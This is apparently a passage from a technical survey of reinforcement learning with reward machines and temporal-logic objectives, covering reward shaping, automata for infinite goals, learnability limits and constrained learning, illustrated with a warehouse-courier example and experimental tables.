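Toro Icarte and colleagues compared these methods with ordinary learning on the product in four simulated worlds. In a small office grid, the agent had to learn four tasks, such as delivering coffee without stepping on a decoration. Over 60 trials, CRM quickly learned to perform all four optimally, far ahead of plain Q-learning. The gap was larger in a grid modelled on Minecraft, with ten crafting tasks and ten random maps, where rewards are so rare that the researchers call plain Q-learning "hopeless". Hierarchical learning started faster than CRM in both worlds but ended with worse policies. The pattern was similar in a "water world", where agents using neural networks had to touch moving coloured balls in a given order.

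The fourth world was HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints. One task gave a reward of 1,000 for each lap between two points within 1,000 steps. By the end of training, CRM averaged nine laps and hierarchical learning about six. The hierarchical agent ran at full speed until it reached each point and then overshot, while CRM learned to brake in time. Ordinary learning on the product did no better than random behaviour, even after 30 million steps.

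CRM did much worse on a second HalfCheetah task, in which the robot had to pass a chain of points and was rewarded only at the last one. Replaying a step as if the machine were in another state helps only if the step would have achieved something in that state, and a robot that has never come near the last point has no such steps. The hierarchical agent, which receives a bonus at every point, finished in under 90 steps. CRM finished in 120 steps in some runs but was unreliable.

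The extra updates also take time. These are average running times for training:

| World | Ordinary learning on the product | CRM | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, one task | 2.5 seconds | 11.9 seconds | 16.1 seconds |
| Minecraft-like grid, all tasks | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes | 62.4 minutes |
| Water world, all tasks | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours | 37.1 hours |
| HalfCheetah, laps | 7.7 hours | 6.4 hours | 5.2 hours |

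CRM is therefore worthwhile when steps in the environment are slow or difficult to collect, as they are for a physical robot, and less so when simulation takes little time or compute. Even with fast simulation, it may find rewards that ordinary learning would never reach.

### Rewarding progress without changing the task

The courier's only reward comes at delivery, and it may take a long time to stumble on one. A designer will be tempted to add a bonus for picking up the parcel. Suppose that the courier can also drop the parcel, that dropping it and picking it up again takes two steps, and that every pick-up pays 0.5. With γ = 0.9, a courier that repeats this forever collects

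0.5 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 0.5 / 0.19 ≈ 2.63,

counted from the first pick-up. If it delivers the parcel two steps after picking it up, it gets 0.5 + 0.81 = 1.31. The best policy is to stand at the shelf and juggle. At this distance from the depot, any bonus above 0.19 has that effect.

The machine in the table above would give a bonus for the transition to "parcel held" only once, because no transition leads back to "no parcel". But it would also stay in "parcel held" after the agent dropped the parcel, and would reward the agent for arriving without it. Adding a transition from "parcel held" to "no parcel" fixes this, but it also lets the agent collect the bonus repeatedly by dropping the parcel and picking it up again.

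Potential-based shaping avoids the problem. The designer assigns a number Φ(u), the potential, to each machine state, and replaces the reward r for a step from u to u′ with

r′ = r + γΦ(u′) − Φ(u).

The agent receives a bonus for moving to a state with a higher potential and a penalty at least as large for moving back. With potentials of 0 for "no parcel" and 0.5 for "parcel held", and a discount factor of 0.9, picking up the parcel gives a bonus of 0.45 and dropping it gives a penalty of 0.5. Because the drop comes one step later, its penalty is discounted to 0.45, which cancels the bonus.

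The general argument is short. Let uₜ be the machine state after t steps. When we add up the discounted shaping terms over a run of T steps, every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and what remains is

γᵀΦ(u_T) − Φ(u₀).

The first term is zero for a run that ends in a terminal state with potential 0, and it approaches zero in a run that never ends. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount, −Φ(u₀), and the order of the policies stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this for MDPs in 1999. The result holds even for a badly chosen potential, but terminal potentials must be zero when runs are finite, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) stresses. If "failed" had a potential of 2, a quick failure could have a higher return than a delivery.

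Toro Icarte and colleagues compute potentials automatically. They treat the machine as a small decision problem in which the agent can make any propositions true at will, and calculate the value v of each state. For the courier with γ = 0.9, "parcel held" is one step from a reward of 1, so v = 1, and "no parcel" is one step further away, so v = 0.9. Terminal states have v = 0. The paper then sets Φ = −v, but Φ = v is equally valid:

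| Step | Original reward | Reward with Φ = v | Reward with Φ = −v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any other step without the parcel | 0 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| Picking up the parcel | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any other step with the parcel | 0 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| Delivering | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Entering the wet corridor without the parcel | 0 | −0.90 | 0.90 |
| Entering the wet corridor with the parcel | 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Return for ∅, {*parcel*}, ∅, {*depot*}** | 0.729 | −0.171 | 1.629 |
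| **Return for ∅, {*parcel*}, {*wet*}** | 0 | −0.900 | 0.900 |

The successful run beats the failed one by 0.729 in all three columns, even though with Φ = −v the courier earns 0.9 or 1 for driving into the water. When the courier fails, it immediately receives the shaping reward it would have collected by carrying on.

The guarantee covers only the best policy, not how fast the agent finds it. In the experiments, shaping helped Q-learning and CRM in the two grid worlds, but it lowered the performance of every method when the agent learned all the water-world tasks together. Shaping also shifts the learned values, which can confuse anyone who reads them as probabilities of success (*Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation*, 2025). If the original reward machine omits something that matters, the shaped one omits it too.

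### Where reward machines come from

A designer can write a machine as small as the courier's by hand. Writing one for a larger task is laborious and error-prone, but language models can now do much of the writing. In *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), one model drafts the machine, the code for its labelling function and a short description of each state, and another criticises the draft. A person may check the result. With machines written by GPT-4o, agents solved three hard grid-world puzzles involving keys and doors on which none of the comparison methods made progress. They also learned to mine a diamond in a Minecraft-like world, where the same algorithm without a machine made very little progress. *RM-VLM* (2026) goes further by using a vision-language model to decide which propositions hold in recorded images, though some of the labels are wrong.

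If the task is already written as a formula in linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf), software can translate it into a reward machine. Every LTLf formula corresponds to a deterministic finite automaton, whose accepting states are those in which the trace so far satisfies the formula. Giving a reward for reaching an accepting state turns the automaton into a reward machine. The translation doesn't add detail that the formula lacks. For example, F *depot* produces one state for "not yet" and one for "done", with no intermediate states to guide learning.

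In *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*, Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024) build reward machines from a planning model, which lists high-level actions with their preconditions and effects. In their example, an agent can build a bridge from wood and iron in a factory or from wood and grass in a toolshed. A machine built from one plan, such as "wood, then iron, then factory", rewards only that sequence, even when the iron is far away and the grass is close. Their machine accepts every plan that the model allows, in every permissible order. They prove that the best policy under this machine is at least as good as the best policy under any single-plan machine. That best policy also reaches the goal as fast as possible if the model leaves out no relevant alternative.

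In one test, the agent had to collect either gold or a gem on a 41 × 41 map. The agent with the permissive machine chose the gem and finished in 60 steps. An agent restricted to reaching the gold by a rope bridge took 63 steps, and one restricted to an iron bridge had not learned to finish after 10 million training steps. However, learning took longer with the permissive machine, and the number of plans can grow exponentially with the number of actions in the model.

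The agent can also infer the machine from experience. It records traces, each with the propositions and the reward at every step, and looks for the smallest machine that gives the same rewards. Suppose the courier has recorded two traces: ∅, {*depot*} with rewards 0, 0, and ∅, {*parcel*}, ∅, {*depot*} with rewards 0, 0, 0, 1. A machine with one state would have to give both 0 and 1 for {*depot*}, so the agent needs a machine with at least two states, and one that changes state at {*parcel*} fits both traces. The agent uses this machine until a new trace contradicts it, then searches again. In partially observable environments, learned machines can also serve as the agent's memory.

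This procedure breaks down if rewards are noisy. If the payment for a delivery varies between 0.8 and 1.2, two identical traces may end with 0.95 and 1.07, and no ordinary machine can reproduce both. Where no trace happens to repeat, a machine may exist, but it will be enormous because it has memorised the noise. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, therefore let each transition output a probability distribution. Their algorithm needs to know a bound ε on how far a reward can stray from the middle of its range, which would be 0.2 in this example. It then repeats the following steps:

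1. The agent acts and learns with its current machine, using QRM, and records every trace.
2. If some reward differs from the machine's expected reward by more than ε, the algorithm saves the trace as a counterexample.
3. It tries to accommodate all counterexamples by adjusting the expected rewards while leaving the machine's structure alone.
4. If that fails, a constraint solver looks for a machine with one state that fits them, then for one with two states, and so on.
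5. The algorithm re-estimates the expected rewards from all the traces that fit and restarts the value estimates.

Corazza and colleagues prove that the agent converges to an optimal policy if the noise never hides a difference that matters. For example, rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1 would hide rewards spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.2, even though their averages are 0.5 and 0.15. In a mining task with fluctuating ore prices, the method learned faster than an alternative that replayed each surprising trace 20 times and averaged the rewards. An earlier algorithm for noise-free rewards kept building larger machines until it ran out of time. In a farming task, the averaging method stalled because it needs repeated traces and they rarely recur there. All three did equally well without noise, so allowing for noise seems to do little harm when there is none. But all three assume that the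 labels are correct, and a *parcel* signal that is sometimes wrong is a much worse problem than a noisy reward.

### Using progress to guide exploration

Toro Icarte and colleagues compute their potentials as if the agent could trigger any transition it likes. Bagatella, Krause and Martius (2024), in *Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic*, instead estimate the transition probabilities and improve the estimate during training. At first, their method assumes that each step leads with equal probability to any automaton state reachable in one transition, including the current one. In the courier's machine, "parcel held" then leads to itself, "delivered" and "failed" with probability 1/3 each. If delivery is worth 1 and there is no discounting before it, the value of "parcel held" satisfies v = v/3 + 1/3, so v = 1/2. The same calculation gives 1/4 for "no parcel".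 With these values as potentials, the courier receives 0.25 for picking up the parcel and loses 0.5 if it then enters a wet corridor, even before its first delivery.

As the agent gathers experience, the method counts which transitions occur and updates their probabilities, so the values change if pick-ups turn out to be rare. In grid worlds, its advantage over other methods grew as the tasks became longer. It also worked with a simulated robot arm, a four-legged robot and HalfCheetah, although those results were noisier. A competing version of counterfactual replay did nothing to keep the agent out of forbidden areas and was less effective on the robots. Bagatella and colleagues suggest this is because replay can create combinations of environment and automaton state that never occur, and a neural network may generalise from them.

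An automaton's current state alone may not show how the agent got there. *Live LTL Progress Tracking* (Brindise, Langbort and Ornik, 2026) proposes marking each part of a formula separately as true, false or open at each step. For example, F *keyA* ∧ F *keyB* requires an agent to collect two keys. Once it has key A, F *keyA* is true, while F *keyB* and the whole formula are still open. Merging consecutive identical sets of marks produces a signature that records the order of events but not their exact timing. A reward machine could then give rewards only for signatures that the agent has not produced before, which would push the agent to find different ways of doing the same task.

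Brindise and colleagues present this as a framework and report no learning experiments. The extra detail may make learning harder. For the rule "whenever α holds, β holds at the next step", an automaton needs four states, whereas five parts with three possible marks each allow up to 243 combinations at every time step. An agent that had to learn a separate value for each combination would lose much of the compactness that makes reward machines useful, so the signatures are probably better for choosing what to explore than for representing the state of the task.

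## Learning to satisfy goals that never end

The courier's reward machine gives a reward at delivery, which ends the run. Suppose the courier must instead patrol the warehouse, returning to the depot infinitely often and never entering the wet corridor, written G F *depot* ∧ G ¬*wet*. No finite run completes this task, so there is no final step to reward. Assume again that the courier sees the floor and knows which propositions are true.

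### Automata for infinite traces

A finite automaton accepts or rejects a trace based on the state it is in when the trace ends, so it can't classify a trace that never ends. A Büchi automaton accepts an infinite trace if it enters an accepting state infinitely often while reading it. The automaton for the patrol has three states. "At depot" is the accepting state, "elsewhere" covers every other safe position, and "failed" is a trap that the automaton enters at *wet* and never leaves. If the courier reaches the depot every tenth step while staying safe, the automaton enters "at depot" infinitely often and accepts the trace. If the courier stays safe but stops visiting the depot, the automaton remains in "elsewhere" from some point on and rejects the trace.

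This automaton is deterministic, because each state and set of propositions lead to exactly one next state. No deterministic Büchi automaton can express persistence, F G *depot*, which requires the courier to eventually stay at the depot forever. Suppose one could. While the courier stays at the depot, the automaton must eventually reach an accepting state, since the courier might never leave. If the courier steps out just after that and comes back, the automaton must reach an accepting state again, and the courier can step out again. Repeating this forever produces a trace that the automaton accepts although the courier never settles.

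A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA) gets round this by allowing a guess. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a tuple ⟨Q, Σ, δ, q₀, B⟩:

- Q is a finite set of states, split into an initial part and an accepting part, and q₀ is the starting state.
- Σ contains the possible sets of propositions.
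- δ gives one next state for each state and set of propositions. In the initial part, it may also offer jumps (ε-moves) into the accepting part, which read nothing.
- B is the set of accepting states. All of them lie in the accepting part, which the automaton never leaves.

The LDBA accepts a trace if some choice of jumps takes it through B infinitely often. For F G *depot*, three states are enough:

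| State | Reads | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| roaming | any set of propositions | roaming |
| roaming | nothing (a jump) | parked |
| parked (accepting) | a set with *depot* | parked |
| parked (accepting) | a set without *depot* | broken |
| broken | any set of propositions | broken |

On the trace ∅, {*parcel*}, ∅, {*depot*}, {*depot*}, …, the automaton stays in "parked" forever if it jumps after the third set. A jump after the second set is too early, because the automaton then reads ∅ in "parked" and moves to "broken".

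In the product of environment and automaton, a jump is an extra action that changes the automaton's state and leaves the courier where it is. By jumping, the courier in effect guesses that it will stay at the depot from now on. It cannot take back a wrong guess during the run, but it can guess differently in the next training episode. Waiting does no harm here, since the courier can jump once it has arrived.

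Unrestricted guesses would not work because resolving them optimally can require knowledge of future events, as Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) point out in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Some LDBAs are unsuitable for the same reason, but standard constructions avoid the problem and cover every LTL formula. The automata can still be large. Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate (2023) state in *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* that their variant grows at most exponentially with the length of the formula if no "until" occurs inside an "always". The main deterministic alternative, the Rabin automaton, can grow doubly exponentially.

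### Rewards for infinite behaviour

A Rabin automaton avoids guesses by using a more complicated test. It has a list of pairs of transition sets (Bᵢ, Gᵢ) and accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run makes only finitely many transitions in Bᵢ and infinitely many in Gᵢ. For F G *depot*, one pair is enough. B contains the transitions made while the agent is away from the depot, and G contains those made while it is there.

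In 2014 Sadigh and colleagues defined a separate reward function for each of these pairs. The agent receives R₊ for a transition in Gᵢ and loses R₋ for one in Bᵢ. They claimed that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability one, so does every policy that maximises one of these rewards, provided the discount factor and the ratio R₋/R₊ are high enough.

Hahn and colleagues disproved this with a two-by-two grid. The agent starts in one corner and must eventually stay forever in either neighbouring cell, without ever entering the opposite corner. In each cell it can rest or go, and going moves it along the row with probability p and along the column otherwise. Going once and then resting always succeeds. But the two neighbouring cells belong to different Rabin pairs, so each reward function rewards resting in only one of them. An agent that lands in the unrewarded cell moves on and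 risks entering the forbidden corner. With p = 1/2, its probability V of reaching the rewarded cell satisfies V = 1/2 + 1/4 · V, because it lands in the unrewarded cell half the time and returns from there to the start half the time. So V = 2/3, and the agent violates the formula in a third of its runs. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the Rabin condition as difficult, and perhaps impossible, to translate into a reward.

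Using a Büchi automaton and paying 1 for each accepting step does not solve the whole problem, because discounted rewards depend on how often the agent succeeds as well as on whether it keeps succeeding. Suppose that the courier must choose between two circuits and cannot switch later:

- The short circuit reaches the depot every 2 steps. To get onto it, the courier has to squeeze past the wet corridor, and with probability 0.2 it skids in.
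- The long circuit reaches the depot every 10 steps and carries no risk.

The long circuit satisfies the patrol formula with probability 1 and the short one with probability 0.8. With γ = 0.99, the short circuit has an expected return of 0.8 × (γ² + γ⁴ + …) ≈ 39.4, while the long one has γ¹⁰ + γ²⁰ + … ≈ 9.5. An agent that maximises ordinary discounted reward therefore picks the circuit that is less likely to satisfy the formula. Raising γ doesn't help, since the short circuit's return is still about four times as large when γ is close to 1. Hahn and colleagues give a similar counterexample, in which the reward-maximising agent takes a risky action although another action satisfies the formula with certainty.

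They fix this by ending runs at random. After each accepting step, the run ends with probability 1 − ζ and gives a reward of 1. Otherwise, it continues without a reward. A run with infinitely many accepting steps receives the reward with probability 1, however far apart those steps are. A run with only k accepting steps receives it with probability 1 − ζᵏ, which approaches 0 as ζ approaches 1. The expected reward is now 0.8 for the short circuit and 1 for the long one, for any ζ.

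When no policy is certain to succeed, ζ has to be high enough for the agent to choose the policy most likely to succeed. For example, one circuit might succeed forever with probability 0.7 and otherwise fail before the first visit, while another succeeds forever with probability 0.5 and otherwise fails after 20 visits. The first circuit scores 0.7 for any ζ below 1. With ζ = 0.9, the second scores 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.9²⁰) ≈ 0.94, so the agent wrongly chooses it. With ζ = 0.99, the second scores only 0.59, so the agent correctly chooses the first. The choice changes at about ζ = 0.975. Hahn and colleagues prove that a threshold below 1 always exists, but its value depends on the environment's transition probabilities, which the agent does not know.

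A high ζ can matter in practice even if some policy is certain to succeed. In one test, the agent chose between two chains of states. The first had many accepting steps but didn't lead to lasting success, while the second did but had no accepting steps along the way. After 20,000 episodes at low ζ, Q-learning rated the chains equally, and a policy that mixed them satisfied the formula half the time. At higher values of ζ, Q-learning learned to choose the second chain.

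Bozkurt and colleagues object that Q-learning without discounting can get stuck on wrong values. For example, if every estimate starts at 1, the updates may never lower any of them. They therefore discount every step, but by different amounts. An accepting state pays 1 − γ_B and has the discount factor γ_B, while every other state pays nothing and has the discount factor γ. If γ approaches 1 much faster than γ_B does, the value of each policy approaches its probability of satisfying the formula. For the two circuits:

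| Measure | Short circuit | Long circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of satisfying the formula | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary discounting, γ = 0.99 | 39.4 | 9.5 |
| Random ending, any ζ | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Two discount factors, γ = 0.99 and γ_B = 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Two discount factors, γ = 0.9999 and γ_B = 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

With γ = 0.99, this method also picks the wrong circuit, because discounting over the ten steps between visits still reduces the return too much. Hasanbeig and colleagues suggest discounting only at rewarded steps, so that the distance between visits no longer lowers the return.

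### Why a fixed number of samples is not enough

Could an agent learn the right policy without knowing where the threshold lies? A learning algorithm is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) if it meets any accuracy ε and confidence 1 − δ that the designer chooses. After a number of samples fixed in advance, its policy's probability of success must, with probability at least 1 − δ, be within ε of the best achievable. The number of samples may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

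Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if there is a fixed number of steps after which it is always possible to tell whether a trace satisfies it. "At the depot at some point in the first 100 steps" meets this condition, but F *depot*, G ¬*wet*, G F *depot* and F G *depot* do not. "At the depot at least once in every 100 steps" also fails, because the deadline repeats forever.

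The proof for F *depot* uses two warehouses that differ only in what buttons A and B in the hall do. In the first, each press of A takes the courier to the depot with probability p, and each press of B drops it into an inescapable pit with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. In the second, the buttons are reversed. The courier sees its exact position but doesn't know which warehouse it is in.

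1. With probability at least (1 − p)ᴺ, nothing happens in N samples, and the agent has no evidence about which warehouse it is in.
2. For any policy, the probabilities of success in the two warehouses add up to 1, because a press that leads to the depot in one leads to the pit in the other.
3. The best policy in each warehouse succeeds with probability 1. If ε is below 1/2, no policy can be within ε of that in both.
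4. So in at least one of the warehouses, an agent without evidence fails to produce a good enough policy with probability at least 1/2.
5. The agent therefore meets the confidence requirement in both warehouses only if ½(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ δ, which means N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For 90% confidence, this requires at least 16 samples when p is 0.1, 1,609 when p is 0.001 and about 1.6 million when p is one in a million. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no number of samples is enough for every warehouse.

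The same argument applies to G ¬*wet* if the pit is the wet corridor. More generally, any formula without a fixed horizon has an infinite trace on which, after any number of steps, later steps can still change whether the formula is satisfied. Yang and colleagues use such a trace to label the states of the two environments so that satisfying the formula is equivalent to reaching the depot.

They also tested several algorithms, including those of Hahn et al. and Bozkurt et al. As p fell from 0.1 to 0.001, the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply. By the theorem, no fixed training budget guarantees that these algorithms will learn a good policy without information about p, though they may still learn one in particular environments.

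### Ways around the limit

One response is to change the objective. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) proves that an objective is learnable if it is uniformly continuous, meaning that for every ε there is a horizon H such that any two traces that agree for H steps have scores within ε of each other. A discounted delivery reward of 1 meets this condition. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, H is 230, because a later delivery is worth less than 0.1. The score for F *depot* violates the condition, since a single visit after a million steps changes it from 0 to 1.

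In the two warehouses, discounting makes learning easier because the hard cases become unimportant. If p is one in a million, even the right button has a discounted value of only about 0.0001, so choosing the wrong one barely reduces the discounted value. The 2023 result covers reward machines with discounting and the scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues at fixed discount factors. It doesn't overturn the 2021 theorem, because the discount factors at which the best policy for the reward is also best for the formula depend on the unknown transition probabilities.

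Another response is to assume more about the environment. *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024) gives an algorithm and defines its regret as the accumulated gap between its probability of satisfying the formula and the best possible probability. For general LTL formulas, the algorithm needs a known lower bound on every nonzero transition probability. If the courier knows that p is at least 0.01, pressing one button 459 times gives it a 99% chance of finding out where that button leads. The assumption is strong, since a robot's designer would have to know a lower bound on the probability of the rarest event that can happen to the robot.

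Another option is to drop the fixed number of samples and require only that the agent eventually learn the best policy. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that this is possible for every LTL formula, by translating the formula into an average reward per step over an infinite run. The reward has to depend on the history of the run. Suppose that a car must visit a petrol station exactly once and can otherwise stay where it is forever. If rewards depend only on single transitions, visiting once and never visiting have the same long-run average, because the effect of one visit averages out to zero over an infinite run. A reward machine can track whether the car has made no visits, one visit or more than one, and give a reward only while the count is one. In general, the machine has to read the environment's states and actions as well as the propositions.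 The agent can then approach an optimal policy by approximately solving a sequence of discounted problems, but it cannot determine how close its current policy is to optimal.

*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) also uses average rewards, but for an agent that learns in a single endless run, without resets. The method requires an environment in which the agent can get from every state to every other, and an "absolute liveness" formula, which no finite stretch of behaviour can violate, such as G F *depot*. Any policy's early mistakes are then recoverable, and the best probability of satisfying the formula is either 0 or 1. An automaton can make mistakes permanent by entering a trap such as "broken", so Kazemi and colleagues construct a reward machine that keeps all states of the product within reach. In their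 experiments, the method reliably found optimal policies in cases where earlier methods failed.

Putting F in front of any formula φ turns it into an absolute liveness formula, F φ. For the patrol, F φ requires the courier to eventually start patrolling safely. The new formula allows any finite number of trips into the wet corridor before then, so it is a poor substitute if one trip would ruin the robot.

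### Goals and safety on simulated robots

The theorems mostly concern environments with finitely many states, but a flying or walking robot has infinitely many. In such settings, rewards for reaching an accepting state are often too rare to learn from. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) addresses this by taking more information from the automaton. It translates the task into a deterministic Büchi automaton and classifies the transitions leaving each state. Transitions into states from which acceptance is impossible define what the agent must avoid, and those that make progress define its current subgoals, which become part of its observations.

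The explicit subgoals allow the use of hindsight experience replay. After a failed attempt, the algorithm relabels the stored run as if the place the robot reached had been its goal. A courier robot that misses the depot and ends up at the loading bay still learns how to get to the loading bay, which can help it reach the depot later.

The algorithm handles safety separately from rewards. It gives each step a safety score c, the robustness degree of the current safety condition, which is negative if the robot violates the condition. It then learns to predict the lowest score that will occur from now on. The target for this prediction is

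y = γ_c · min(c, Q_c) + (1 − γ_c) · c,

where Q_c is the prediction for the next step and γ_c rises towards 1 during training. If c is 0.5 now but the predicted minimum from the next step onwards is −0.2, then y approaches −0.2. The robot chooses the action with the highest expected reward among those with a positive safety prediction. The more common approach is to limit the sum of future costs, which requires the designer to choose a limit and the agent to predict a total that depends on the distant future.

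Manganaris and colleagues compared their algorithm with two others. Counterfactual experience for reward machines (CRM), here with reward shaping, ended a run at any violation. The Logical Options Framework learned a separate policy for each subgoal, with a penalty of 1,000 for unsafe steps. After 5 million training steps (per subgoal policy for the Logical Options Framework), the success rates for a simulated point mass, quadcopter and four-legged robot, in that order, were:

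| Task | Automaton Constrained Q-Learning | Logical Options Framework | CRM with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two goals in order | 84%, 100%, 99% | 99%, 99%, 91% | 0%, 0%, 1% |
| Two goals in any order | 99%, 93%, 99% | 100%, 93%, 76% | 61%, 0%, 3% |
| One goal, always avoiding a region | 100%, 95%, 85% | 0%, 15%, 9% | 4%, 3%, 4% |
| Two goals, avoiding a region until the first | 60%, 98%, 88% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 3%, 0%, 0% |
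| Endless loop between two goals, always avoiding a region | 63%, 83%, 78% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% |

The advantage is largest on tasks with forbidden regions. Success fell sharply when either new component was removed. Without hindsight replay, average success on the first four tasks fell from 92% to 13%. With summed costs instead of the minimum, success on the two non-looping tasks with forbidden regions fell from 75% to 5%.

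Only one task in the table, the endless loop, never ends, and the evidence for it is weaker. A run counted as successful if the robot completed at least one loop in 1,000 steps without a violation, which is little evidence that it would continue forever. The success rates are also far too low for a safety rule that must always hold. The convergence proof applies only to finite environments and assumes unlimited training.

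A six-joint robot arm carried out a task with three goals and two forbidden areas in a real storage cabinet, using a policy trained in a simulation with identical geometry. The method needs a deterministic Büchi automaton, so it cannot handle persistence goals such as F G *depot* (eventually reach the depot and stay there forever). Manganaris and colleagues leave partial observability to future work.

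### Policies for formulas they were not trained on

These methods each train an agent for one formula. A warehouse operator would prefer a courier that could follow a new formula without retraining. LTL2Action, which Vaezipoor and colleagues introduced in 2021, gives the formula to a neural network as an input. After each step, it rewrites the formula to show what remains. For example, F(*parcel* ∧ F *depot*) becomes F *depot* once the courier picks up the parcel. This approach fails for endless tasks such as G F *depot*, which stays the same after every visit. The formula never reduces to "true", so the agent never receives a reward for satisfying it.

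DeepLTL, which Jackermeier and Abate introduced in 2025, translates the formula into an LDBA and searches for paths that lead to a cycle through an accepting state. It gives the policy one such path as a sequence of stages, each listing the sets of propositions to bring about and the sets to avoid. These lists become long when many propositions can be true at once.

*Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) introduces StructLTL, a method that replaces the lists with short logical conditions. With four propositions a, b, c and d, for instance, the sets {a}, {a, b}, {a, d} and {a, b, d} become a ∧ ¬c. A policy that has separately learned to bring about a and to avoid c can then combine the two. The network also takes later stages of the sequence into account, since how the agent completes one stage may make the next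 impossible.

During training, the agent receives random sequences of conditions. It gets a reward of 1 for completing a sequence and -1 for doing something that the current stage forbids. When it receives a new formula, software builds the LDBA and lists the possible paths, and the agent follows the one with the highest estimated value. It chooses again whenever the LDBA's state changes. For "visit red at some point, or eventually stay in green forever", the LDBA offers one jump for each option, and the agent can take whichever looks easier from its current position.

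An earlier version by Giuri, Jackermeier and Abate (2025), under the same title, gave the agent a discounted reward for every visit to an accepting state. This is the same ordinary discounting that led the courier to choose the riskier circuit. The later version's rewards for completing or violating a sequence fit the formula better, but they are still an approximation.

Jackermeier and colleagues tested the methods on tasks that end, in a navigation world and in a warehouse where the agent moves crates and vases. The average success rates are:

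| Test | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | StructLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 8 formulas | 49% | 89% | 95% |
| Warehouse, 10 formulas | 41% | 77% | 93% |

In one warehouse task, which resembles the courier's, the agent must pick up a crate and put it down in region B without putting it down anywhere else first. LTL2Action succeeded in 41% of runs, DeepLTL in 67% and StructLTL in 95%. StructLTL also did well on conditions more complex than any in its training, which joined at most two propositions with "and". On six tasks that joined three, it succeeded in 77% to 97% of runs, while DeepLTL succeeded in 4% to 78%.

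Looking ahead proved important in the navigation world, where all green zones vanish once the agent enters a purple one. On three tasks that required the agent to account for this, GenZ-LTL, a method that considers one subgoal at a time, succeeded in 49% to 65% of runs, while StructLTL succeeded in 92% to 94%. GenZ-LTL was faster when it succeeded, helped by a hand-designed simplification of the robot's observations.

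For endless tasks, Jackermeier and colleagues counted how many accepting cycles the agent completed in 1,000 steps. StructLTL completed more cycles than DeepLTL on 17 of 18 formulas. This count has the same weakness as the courier's discounted reward, because a higher number can mean that the agent is faster rather than more likely to continue forever.

StructLTL assumes that the labelling function is known and correct, and that the designer knows which combinations of propositions can occur. Labelling errors are especially damaging when the task never ends. Suppose that the courier patrols a dry corridor and takes *wet* from its 90% reliable sensor, with independent errors. The automaton moves to "failed" at the first false alarm, which has a 65% chance of occurring within ten crossings and a 99% chance within 44.

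## Enforcing constraints when the state is visible

An agent that learns only from rewards must break a rule to learn that breaking it lowers its reward. If water would ruin the courier, this is a poor way to teach it to avoid the wet corridor. A designer can impose the ban by subtracting a penalty from the reward for every violation, limiting the expected number of violations, or blocking actions that could lead to one. As before, the courier sees the floor and knows which propositions are true.

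### Penalties, limits on expected cost, and shields

It is hard to choose the right size for a penalty. For a courier with an unreliable sensor, any finite penalty was too small once the risk was low enough. Reward can also outweigh a penalty when the agent sees the full state. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) tests an environment called "crossroads", in which the agent chooses one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps. One road is safe, while the other gives more reward but can end in an unsafe state. Despite a strong penalty, a Q-learning agent learned to take the risky road. Excluding penalties, it earned 9.57 on average, compared with 5.12 on the safe road, and 40.1% of its runs were unsafe. Ignoring discounting, the safe road is the better choice only if the penalty for a violation is greater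 than (9.57 − 5.12) / 0.401 ≈ 11.1.

Very large penalties can also reduce the reward an agent earns. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), an agent with large penalties in a small grid world ended up with less reward than both an agent without them and a shielded agent.

A Lagrangian method adjusts the penalty automatically. Let J_R(π) be the expected return of policy π and J_C(π) its expected cost, where each violation costs 1. The designer wants the highest J_R(π) for which J_C(π) is at most d. The algorithm looks for a policy that maximises

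J_R(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d),

where the multiplier λ ≥ 0 acts as the penalty. During training, it raises λ when the measured cost is above d and lowers it when the cost is below d.

Suppose d is 0.05 at the crossroads. While λ is below 11.1, the agent prefers the risky road, whose cost of 0.401 pushes λ up. Above 11.1, the agent prefers the safe road, whose cost of 0 brings λ back down. The best policy within the limit takes the risky road in about one run out of eight. This policy respects the limit on average, but individual runs can still end badly. Early in training, λ may also be far too low. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) notes that Lagrangian methods often work well in practice but cannot provably guarantee safety at any given time.

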